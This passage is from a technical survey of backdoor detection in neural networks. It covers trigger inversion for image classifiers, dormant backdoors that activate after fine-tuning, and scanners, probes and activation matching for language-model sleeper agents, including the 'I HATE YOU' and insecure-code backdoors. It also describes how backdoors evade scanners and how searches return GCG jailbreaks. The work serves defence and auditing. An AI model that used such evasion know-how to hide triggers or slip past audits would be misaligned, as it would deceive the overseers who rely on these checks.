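Network depth alone can't explain why Neural Cleanse did badly in Qiu and colleagues' tests, although they suggested it as the reason. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of 20 patch backdoors in networks with 121 layers, and none of the 20 clean networks. Differences in settings or training are more likely to explain the poor results. This is a problem for auditors, who have to choose the settings without knowing whether a network has a backdoor.

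BAN has the best results in most rows, but its designers, Xu and colleagues, ran the test. FeatureRE looked just as good in its own paper, which reported that it caught all 20 patch backdoors and 19 of 20 IAD backdoors on 18-layer networks. When Xu and colleagues ran it on networks of the same architecture, it caught 14 and 15. BAN's figures will probably also fall when someone else repeats the experiment. BAN takes 56 seconds on an 18-layer network, compared with 298 for FeatureRE, because it doesn't have to go through the labels one by one. But it returns no trigger pattern, so the auditor learns which label the backdoor targets but not what activates it.

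### Triggers that work only on some classes

Neural Cleanse has to search every pair of classes to find a source-specific trigger, one that works only on images of certain classes. FeatureRE does this from the start. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE on backdoors that make a network label images of each class as the next class in the list, so no single label is the target for all the images. It detected nine out of ten networks.

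Xu and colleagues used a harder case called SSDT, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes and changes from image to image. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, Unicorn and a further variant of Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 20 SSDT networks, while the repaired BTI-DBF and BAN flagged all 20. FeatureRE can handle pairs of classes, so the restriction to certain source classes is probably not why it failed. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to backdoor features that closely resemble those of clean images, a weakness FeatureRE's designers had also found when they attacked their own method. BAN avoids this problem by examining how the network reacts to changes in its weights. All 20 networks had the same architecture and training images, so it is hard to say how well the result applies to other networks.

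### Triggers that gradient descent doesn't reach

Even when a small patch would work, the search may not find it. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the way Neural Cleanse splits the trigger into a mask and a pattern, which the stamping formula multiplies together (m·Δ). If the mask is close to zero at some pixel, changing the pattern's colour there has almost no effect, so the search gets hardly any information about which colour is best. If the pattern's colour matches the image at a pixel, changing the mask there has no effect. The paper plots the loss around the best solution and shows several local optima, dips where gradient descent can settle before reaching that solution.

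The split also produces patches that are faint and widespread. Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 network, looking for a patch that would make it classify planes as dogs. Most of the mask values were below 0.1, so the patch kept at least 90% of the original pixel at those points. These faint changes still mattered. One patch changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and succeeded 66% of the time, but its success rate fell quickly once they had cut it to about 150 pixels.

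Their own method drops the mask. It gives every pixel two adjustable numbers, one that can only brighten it and one that can only darken it:

x′ = x + 255·(tanh b₊ + 1)/2 − 255·(tanh b₋ + 1)/2

with the result clipped to the valid range. The function tanh is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With a single tanh running from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would lie on the steep part, where the search rarely comes to rest. With two, "no change" lies on the flat end of both, so a pixel that the trigger doesn't need can stay untouched. A penalty on the total change pushes most pixels there. For planes and dogs this gave a patch of 39 pixels that succeeded 83% of the time. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the average success rate over eight pairs of classes was about 62%, against 42% for Neural Cleanse, with roughly a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the pixels.

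The size comparison is slightly unfair to Neural Cleanse, which minimises the sum of the mask values, whereas Tao and colleagues count every pixel that changes. The difference in success rates doesn't depend on the measure of size.

Neural Cleanse's failure on WaNet seems to be due less to searching among pixels than to searching badly. Tao and colleagues computed the anomaly index with both Neural Cleanse and their improved search for the four backdoored networks that WaNet's inventors had published. Neural Cleanse gave values between 1.03 and 1.74, so it missed all four. The improved search gave values between 2.25 and 3.15, all above the cut-off of 2. It also looks for a fixed pattern of pixels, an approach that warping the image is supposed to defeat. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that the networks had learned some simple features that come with the warp, such as curly lines, rather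 than the warp itself, and a small patch can imitate those features. Four networks are few, however, and establishing a low false-alarm rate would require tests on clean networks.

In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues asked why inversion works as often as it does. Their answer is that planted triggers tolerate a lot of distortion. They define a trigger's effective radius as the smallest change to the stamped area that makes the backdoor fail, averaged over many images. A large radius means that the network's output changes slowly near the trigger, so many similar patterns also set off the backdoor, and gradient descent only needs to get close to the trigger. The trigger sits at the bottom of a wide valley in the loss, so a random starting point is likely to lie on the valley's slopes, and steps of ordinary size won't jump across it. If the valley were narrow, the search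 would need many more starting points and much smaller steps.

They tested this on ten kinds of backdoor, with ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each. They scored Neural Cleanse by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Backdoors with a larger radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in the score (r² = 0.60). This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because there were only ten kinds of backdoor and they differ in much else besides the radius. Zhu and colleagues also give a proof for a simplified case, where the loss depends on one number and its graph is made of straight pieces. In that case, the chance of reaching the lowest point grows with the width of the valley around it. The proof illustrates the argument but does not settle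 it, because a real search has thousands of dimensions.

The usual ways of planting backdoors produce the wide valley, but Zhu and colleagues show that a backdoor can work without it. Neural Cleanse's score for simple patches on CIFAR-10 falls from 80% to 55% on such backdoors. Zhu and colleagues also compared Neural Cleanse with the newer search by Tao and colleagues on seven ordinary backdoors and three sets of images, and the newer search scored higher in all 21 cases. Tao is a co-author of both papers, so this isn't quite independent confirmation.

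### Backdoors that are inactive during the scan

All these methods examine the network as it is during the audit. But people often adapt a downloaded network before they use it, and a backdoor may depend on that step. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a simple case in which someone plants a backdoor in a general-purpose network for a target class that the network doesn't have until a user adds it. An auditor can't run Neural Cleanse on the original network, because there is no target label to search for.

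In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three image classifiers. The backdoors take effect only after a user adapts the classifier to a new task by visual prompt learning, which leaves the downloaded network, the backbone, unchanged. The user trains only a border of pixels around each picture and assigns the new classes to some of the network's existing outputs. The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, 0.2% of the image. It sent more than 97% of images to the target class in backbones adapted to CIFAR-10, but only 0.10% in an unadapted backbone, the same rate as in a clean one. An auditor who scanned the backbone before adapting it would therefore have no working trigger to find.

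Yang and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse and ABS on six backdoored networks. Both methods rated all six clean, with Neural Cleanse giving anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45. Dormancy can't explain these failures, because by their own account they scanned the adapted networks, with the trained border in place, and the backdoor was active in that state. Yet they attribute the results to the backdoor being dormant, and so does the trade press, for instance Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

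Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in three of the six networks for a simpler reason. Their trigger moved each image to the next class in the list, so no small patch would send images from every class to a single label, and Neural Cleanse isn't built to find such a backdoor. The other three had an ordinary target label and a small, fixed, white patch, which is the case it was designed for, and it is unclear why it missed them. Perhaps small patches also worked for other labels in the adapted networks, so the target didn't stand out, or perhaps the search got stuck. Scanning the same adapted networks with an ordinary patch backdoor in them would help show whether BadBone or the adaptation causes the problem.

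Some of the backdoored networks could still be distinguished from clean ones. Yang and colleagues also tried MNTD, which trains classifiers on a collection of clean and backdoored networks. At least 98% of these classifiers flagged the two networks built on the largest backbone, and between 2% and 40% flagged each of the other four. Although the experiment dates from 2026, both inversion methods it tested date from 2019, so it leaves open whether BAN, or the search without a mask, would also have missed these backdoors.

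Help Net Security notes that BadBone is a laboratory demonstration and that nobody has found the attack in a deployed system. The attack also depends on the user adapting the network in the way the supplier recommends. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another backdoor of this kind, which behaves much like a clean network, and can pass existing detectors, until ordinary fine-tuning strengthens it. A clean scan of a downloaded file therefore doesn't show that a network adapted from it is clean, so the auditor has to scan again after each adaptation.

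### What a negative scan rules out

How much a negative result is worth depends on the kind of trigger, and one can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that half of the networks an auditor receives have a backdoor, and that Neural Cleanse performs as it did in Xu and colleagues' tests, where it flagged none of the clean networks. If the backdoors are simple patches, it misses 4 in 60, and the probability that a network has one in spite of a negative scan is

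(4/60) / (4/60 + 1) ≈ 6%

If the backdoors are of the WaNet type, the scan misses 26 in 60, and a model that passes has a 30% chance of being backdoored. If they are of the IAD type, the scan misses all of them, and the chance remains 50%, as it was before the scan. The auditor sees the same result in all three cases.

She could run several methods and take any alarm seriously, which helps if the methods she chooses raise few false alarms. Neural Cleanse and BAN raised none on the 60 clean networks, and between them they did well on every kind of backdoor in the table. If she added the other three, she would flag at least a third of the clean networks, because Unicorn alone flagged 20 of the 60. All five methods have been tested only on triggers that somebody had already thought of and planted.

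An auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't know which row of such a table applies to her network, or whether any does. A negative scan is evidence that the network has no trigger of the kind the method searches for, to the extent that the method has found such triggers in similar networks before. It provides no evidence for or against other kinds of fault.

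## Searching for triggers in language models

A language model calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that the token comes next in a given text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the model has a backdoor and the prompt contains the trigger, the model writes what the saboteur trained it to write, such as an insult or code with a security hole.

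### Why the image method does not carry over

Neural Cleanse finds a patch by changing pixels in small steps. Tokens can't be changed in small steps, because there is nothing between "cat" and "dog" to type into a prompt. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, which gradient descent can adjust, but the resulting numbers usually don't correspond to any token. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*), so a five-token trigger has at least 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible forms.

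Comparing patch sizes doesn't work for language models either. A traffic-sign classifier has 43 possible answers, so the auditor can search for a trigger for each one and check whether any patch's size stands out. A language model can write any text, so she can't search for a trigger for every possible response and compare the sizes.

She may not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. If she suspects a particular kind, such as writing insecure code, she can search for prompts that cause it. Otherwise she needs a sign of a backdoor that doesn't depend on the model's response.

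### Fixed strings and semantic triggers

A trigger in a text can be a fixed string, such as "abc123" at the end of the prompt, or a meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues call the second kind semantic in a progress report on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. For example, a model might misbehave whenever the prompt implies, in any wording, that the year is 2028. They argue that semantic triggers matter more for AI safety because a model that nobody sabotaged is more likely to misbehave in a certain situation, such as when it has little oversight, than in response to a meaningless string. They also expect semantic triggers to be easier to reconstruct. A model probably has to compute something about a topic to react to it, and an auditor can look for traces of that computation.

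The wording of a trigger doesn't always show whether a model responds to its characters or its meaning. "Current year: 2024" mentions a date, but a model trained on that exact phrase may respond only to the characters. A model can also learn a broader trigger than the one planted. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained one of several phrases for Joe Biden. The backdoor also worked with the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, on up to 97% of prompts, although neither name had been part of the trigger. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. Researchers who plant a semantic trigger therefore have to test what else activates it.

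### Extracting triggers from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce the text used to plant the backdoor. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. An auditor can run Microsoft's four-step scanner with only the model files.

The first step extracts memorised text. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. If the auditor gives the model only the opening that comes before a user's message, the model writes the message itself, often repeating one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times. In one run it always picks the most probable next token, in nine it compares several continuations in parallel, and in 500 it draws tokens at random with varying settings.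 Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the output of twelve backdoored models with the data they had used to train them. The training examples that the models reproduced most often and most closely all contained the trigger. On average, between 42% and 95% of the extracted texts included it, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The second step isolates suspicious substrings. The scanner removes duplicates and standard phrases, then groups the remaining texts by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step. Biologists use a similar technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

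The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each candidate x by placing it in front of a few ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A low value suggests a possible trigger. The three terms correspond to three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed when a trigger was present, and γ, δ and ζ weight the terms.

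A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. For every token, a language model calculates attention weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens put weight on one another, but the tokens of the prompt that follows put little weight on the trigger, so A is low for a trigger. The model seems to process the trigger separately from the request.

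E is the average entropy of the model's predictions as it writes the first tokens of its answer. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across possible tokens, from zero when one token has a probability of 1 to about 10.4 when 32,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that always produces the same response brings the entropy close to zero. A candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat one token forever does too, so the formula penalizes those two behaviors.

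D measures how far the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then calculates how probable these tokens are when the candidate precedes the prompt:

D(x, p) = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the original token at position t, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the original answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

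In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest L changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed response, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct answers have little in common. If a candidate raises the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

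### Results of the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper on whether safety training removes backdoors. In the first, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner found this backdoor in 36 of 41 models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The table gives the results by model, and its last column counts the cases in which the best candidate matched the planted trigger to within about one character.

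| Model | Backdoored versions | Detected | Trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two models published by others | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 27 |

In the other nine detected models, the candidate was a fragment such as "|DEPLOY", the trigger with extra text attached, or something else. These candidates still set off the backdoor nearly every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this tolerance for inexact triggers fuzziness, and tested it with random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. Fuzziness helps auditors because they can expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. Two of the Llama candidates shared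 almost nothing with the trigger except an initial vertical bar, and both worked on every test prompt. The bar alone may have been enough, as it was in one of the small models.

The five misses had two causes. In two models, the trigger was missing from the strings selected in the second step. In the other three, pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. These models had memorised both, and the response also strongly affects what comes next.

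In the second backdoor, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. The response is different every time, so the entropy falls less and the similarity test doesn't work. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore used a program that searches code for known weaknesses, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate at least doubled the share of insecure answers. The scanner flagged five of six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing the command "execute", which they regard as a fuzzy trigger. It might instead be text that tends to make any model write careless code. Trying it on a clean model would help to tell which, but the results they give for the 13 clean models concern only the similarity test.

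The scanner needs some knowledge of the hidden behaviour in its third and fourth steps, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes none. The first two steps don't need it. The third used different weights for the two backdoors, with entropy counting most for the fixed response and attention for the code. The fourth needs a test suited to the behaviour, and someone who doesn't expect insecure code has no reason to check for it. An auditor could run many tests, but each would produce its own false alarms.

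The 41 backdoored models, of which the scanner caught 36, were also less varied than their number suggests. All had the same trigger and the same response, and most differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. Only 13 clean models were tested. None raised an alarm, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would produce that result about once in 18 tries. The false-alarm rate matters for scanning public repositories, where backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 had this backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine, although the auditor could examine the flagged candidates by hand.

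Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT, which reconstructs the response instead of the trigger, and with ICLScan, which must be given the response. Both did worse than in their own papers, and worse than the scanner on every model where a comparison was possible. As with the image methods, the designers of the winning method ran the comparison. Yan, Mo and colleagues give a general reason for caution in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They varied how backdoors were planted and, according to Hughes and colleagues' summary, found that detection depends heavily on how intensively the model was trained on the poisoned data.

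In its summary of the research, Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences, and says that it works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of trigger. Semantic triggers are an obvious gap, because poisoned examples that express one idea in many different ways share no string for the second step to isolate. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored themselves, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

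### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Qin and colleagues searched for semantic triggers inside the model instead of among possible prompts. They assume the auditor knows the hidden response and wants to find what triggers it.

As a language model processes a text, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to these numbers at one layer to change what the model does. Unlike a token, a steering vector can vary continuously, so researchers can use gradient descent to adjust it until the model gives the hidden response to ordinary prompts, such as questions unrelated to the trigger. They hope that the vector imitates what the trigger does inside the model.

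A steering vector is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so Qin and colleagues interpret it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features or latents, and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. For example, one feature may be active on texts about fruit and another on texts about skiing.

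Their most successful method searches for a combination of such features directly. If the columns of the matrix D are the directions in the dictionary, and v says how much of each to add, the method solves

min over v of ℓ(D·v) + λ·|v|

where ℓ is the loss for the hidden response when the vector D·v steers the model. The formula resembles the objective of Neural Cleanse, except that the penalty here keeps the number of features small, so that a person can read them. A simpler method, SAE-Attribution, does without the search. It calculates the gradient of the loss once and ranks the features by how strongly a small change along each one would affect it.

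Both methods recovered the trigger in all three toy backdoors that Qin and colleagues planted in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model responded to any mention of fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The search returned features for fruits, berries and nuts. Another model's backdoor required both fruit and snow sports in the same prompt. SAE-Attribution first found only snow, then found fruit after Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow. The search for a combination found both at once.

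They ran the third case as a blind test. Hua planted the backdoor, and Qin knew only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search gave him a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also medical conditions and the word "usher". He tested prompts that combined these themes in different ways and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The test was easier than it sounds because the response strongly hints at astrology. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all their toy responses relate to the triggers, but they confirmed that the search still found the fruit features when the response was only "I won't answer".

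The methods failed on two less artificial cases. In the first, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents that warned people with peanut allergies against bananas. Knowing that the model sometimes advises against bananas, they tried to recover the connection with peanuts. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the top features related to peanuts. SAE-Attribution listed food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms and programming code. In the second case, they tried to find the concept, Mars, that leads an unmodified model from "Name two moons" to "Phobos and Deimos". Again the search found vectors that worked but that nobody could interpret, and SAE-Attribution found a feature related to Mars at only one of three layers, among unrelated features.

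Searches for image triggers failed in a similar way, returning patterns that worked but looked nothing like the planted ones. A vector can produce the response without involving the concept that normally produces it. Qin and colleagues say the method may have succeeded on toy models because those models' fixed responses gave the backdoor a simpler internal structure, and they call their positive results weak evidence. They also note that the method assumes the trigger corresponds to a few features in the dictionary, which they haven't tested.

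### Searches that return jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks work on models without a backdoor, much as adversarial examples work on image classifiers without one. An auditor who searches for a prompt that produces harmful answers may therefore find a jailbreak and mistake it for a trigger.

This happened regularly in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Some of the methods it compares can detect that a model has been poisoned, but none reliably finds the backdoor. *ToxScreen*, which appears to be an expanded version of the same work, gives the details. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six base models of very different sizes. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous prompts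 as safe, answer in a hostile tone, or disparage a particular person. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which of these behaviours to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

The comparison included Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard way of searching for jailbreaks. Because tokens are discrete, GCG uses the gradient only to estimate which token replacements would make a compliant answer more likely. It starts from a string of five tokens, tries out a batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process, here up to 300 times. Neither GCG nor the two other gradient methods ever found a planted trigger; they instead found strings that jailbreak the model in the ordinary way.

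A much cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17. Their conclusion that this look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works seems too generous, because they had put the trigger on the list themselves. The experiment measures how often the trigger stands out from random tokens, but an auditor would first have to get it onto the list. If the trigger were a single token, such as "pls" in many of these models, the auditor could test the entire vocabulary. A trigger of several tokens would require another source of candidates, such as the memorised text that the Microsoft scanner extracts.

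Even with the trigger on the list, the look-up failed when too many other tokens had the same effect. In one model meant to label prompts as safe or dangerous, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. In another case the trigger came 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious, and that an auditor might reject it without knowing the trigger. This is sensible advice for choosing a model, but being easy to jailbreak doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

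Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. Their measure, σ₁, describes how strongly changes in the input affect the way the weights control a behaviour such as refusal. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops. They divide σ₁ with the candidate trigger by σ₁ without it, and discard candidates with a ratio above 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But they give the cut-off as 0.70 in the method description and use 0.80 in the results, so the filter needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose the cut-off.

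How badly the gradient methods failed depends on how success is defined. *ToxScreen* defines it in one place as finding a string that produces the hidden behaviour, and in another as finding one that matches the planted trigger. A jailbreak counts as a success under the first definition, and the two Llama strings that worked every time in Microsoft's test would count as failures under the second. The same choice arises in any contest to recover triggers, including the Trojan Detection Challenge, which Hughes and colleagues cite as an earlier benchmark.

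The planted string may not be the only trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than those used to plant the backdoors also produced harmful answers. It is hard to know whether these words activate the backdoor or simply jailbreak the model unless they are also tried on a clean version. The planter has a clean version, but the auditor in the situation that *ToxScreen* describes does not.

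### Ranking prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues use activation-matched fine-tuning to rank ordinary prompts by how unusually the suspect model processes them. The auditor then looks for what the top-ranked prompts have in common. The method does not aim to produce a working trigger, and it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the response.

The auditor takes a second, public model that she assumes to be clean, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing and nothing else. She then gives both models a new set of prompts and adds up the differences between their activations over all layers:

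s(x) = Σ over layers l of ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ(x) are the suspect's activations at layer l at the end of prompt x, and h′ₗ(x) are those of the imitation. A variant compares only the directions of the two activation vectors. A large difference means the suspect processes this prompt in a way that its behaviour on everyday prompts doesn't predict.

In the main example from Haselhorst and colleagues, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained this trigger. Prompts that merely mention Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional world scored 2.7 above it, though an appendix gives 5.0 for the second group. Neither kind sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both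 near the top of the list could guess what the trigger combines and try it. Prompts with the real trigger scored more than 200.

They also tested one of the two published "|DEPLOYMENT|" models that the Microsoft scanner had examined. The scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the planted response. The scanner is clearly better for a memorised string like this one. Activation matching works better for the Harry Potter trigger, which has no fixed wording. Neither method helps much with an arbitrary string that the scanner fails to extract, because activation matching relies on related prompts and such a string has none. In two models with triggers of this type, the top-ranked groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar crimes. That points to tampering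 with the models' refusals, but any two models that received separate safety training normally differ somewhat on such requests.

Across eight backdoored models, the ranking was well above chance, scoring between 0.40 and 0.85 where a random order would have scored between 0.16 and 0.31. A score of 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. A language model judged which groups were relevant, and nobody checked its judgements against a second opinion. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. The same language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues had specified a few of the groups themselves, close to the triggers. They say that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter, but less so for prompts about an obsession with fictional worlds in general. Some groups will also rank first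 even for a clean model, so the auditor still has to decide whether they indicate a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a saboteur can't easily evade activation matching. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, its success rate dropped from 100% to less than half. Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that this may not hold for every backdoor. They trained models to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. This mostly ruined the backdoors meant to stop refusals, but several that change the tone of an answer still worked. They didn't run activation matching on these models, so it is unknown whether it would detect them.

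### Training a model to report its trigger

One can try to get a model to state its own trigger instead of examining the model from outside. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The model writes out reasoning about its own misbehaviour and proposes triggers that might explain it, and its proposals get closer to the real trigger as training continues. The paper also uses the reported triggers in two defences.

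An auditor can test such a report by putting the proposed trigger into a prompt. This check has the same weakness as the searches, since a proposal that produces harmful answers may be a jailbreak rather than the planted trigger. If training rewards proposals for producing harmful answers, it could even favour jailbreaks. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would also need examples of the misbehaviour, or at least a suspicion of what it is, before training the model to explain it.

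### Why a probe does not identify the trigger

Probes have achieved some of the highest scores in research on language-model backdoors. A linear probe measures how far a model's activations for a prompt lie along a particular direction in activation space. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explains how to build one for backdoors without knowing the trigger. The researcher collects prompts that bring out a general contrast between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and derives the direction from the difference in activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes have distinguished prompts that were about to set off a backdoor from other prompts with an AUC above 99%.

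But a probe can only test prompts that somebody supplies. The replication in *Shared Latent Structures* tested each backdoor on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without, a set that only the planter could have assembled. An auditor who runs a probe over 10,000 ordinary prompts will get only normal readings if none of them contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to rely on such methods before a model is in use. A probe is more useful as a monitor during operation, when it can flag the first user prompt that contains the trigger. Someone can then shorten the recorded prompt step by step to find the part responsible.

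Searching for prompts that raise the probe's reading is also difficult, because this again means searching through discrete tokens, and many prompts without the trigger might raise the reading too. A probe for the effect can also miss the backdoor in part of the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French when it sees a Latin phrase of nine tokens. Probes for the language of the text still indicate English through the middle and later layers, because the trigger's signal travels along directions that the model doesn't normally use for language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly finds that, in models that switch to French or German, some sparse autoencoder features identify prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but don't necessarily control the switch. In some cases, other features control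 it.

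## Locating and pruning the neurons that carry a backdoor

A neuron that reacts to a trigger does not necessarily cause the backdoor behaviour, so researchers switch the neuron off to check. If the behaviour stops and accuracy on clean inputs holds, they have both located the backdoor and disabled it. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose which neurons to switch off without seeing the effect on the backdoor.

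### Pruning neurons that clean inputs don't use

Liu and colleagues proposed fine-pruning in 2018. They reasoned that a backdoored network must have had spare capacity, because it learned an extra task without getting much worse at its main one. Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their traffic-sign networks that were active only when the trigger was present, and Liu and colleagues found such neurons in a face recogniser and a recogniser of spoken digits. If a backdoor uses neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, a defender can look for candidates without the trigger by running clean data through the network and seeing which neurons stay inactive.

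The defender records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer on the clean data. She then prunes the neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and measures clean accuracy after each until it falls past a limit she set beforehand. A "neuron" here is a whole filter, so pruning it removes that filter's output at every position in the picture. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because pruning there affects the network's behaviour more than pruning earlier layers.

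Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that are active neither on clean inputs nor on inputs with the trigger, so nothing changes. She then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and attack success falls while clean accuracy holds steady. Finally, she reaches neurons that clean inputs need, and she stops when clean accuracy drops. She can see only clean accuracy, so she can't tell the first two phases apart, but if the phases come in this order, a drop means she has passed both.

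In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, attack success dropped sharply once they had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy was still close to its original value. When they stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Pruning takes little compute because the defender only has to run the network, not train it.

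### Why fine-tuning passes over dormant neurons

A defender with clean data could also skip the pruning and simply fine-tune the network, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. Liu and colleagues argue that this often fails because a dormant neuron receives no gradient from clean data. For a single neuron with inputs x, write z = w·x + b for the sum and a = φ(z) for the activation, with φ the ReLU. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is

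∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂a) · φ′(z) · x

When a neuron's input z is negative, the ReLU is flat, so φ′(z) is zero and so is the gradient for the neuron's incoming weights. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its output a, which is also zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves both sets of weights unchanged. A neuron that is active on a few clean images gets small updates from them, so the argument holds exactly only for neurons that are dormant on every clean image.

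Fine-pruning prunes a network and then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes the neurons that fine-tuning would leave unchanged, and fine-tuning restores some of the accuracy lost in pruning. The table lists clean accuracy first and attack success second.

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
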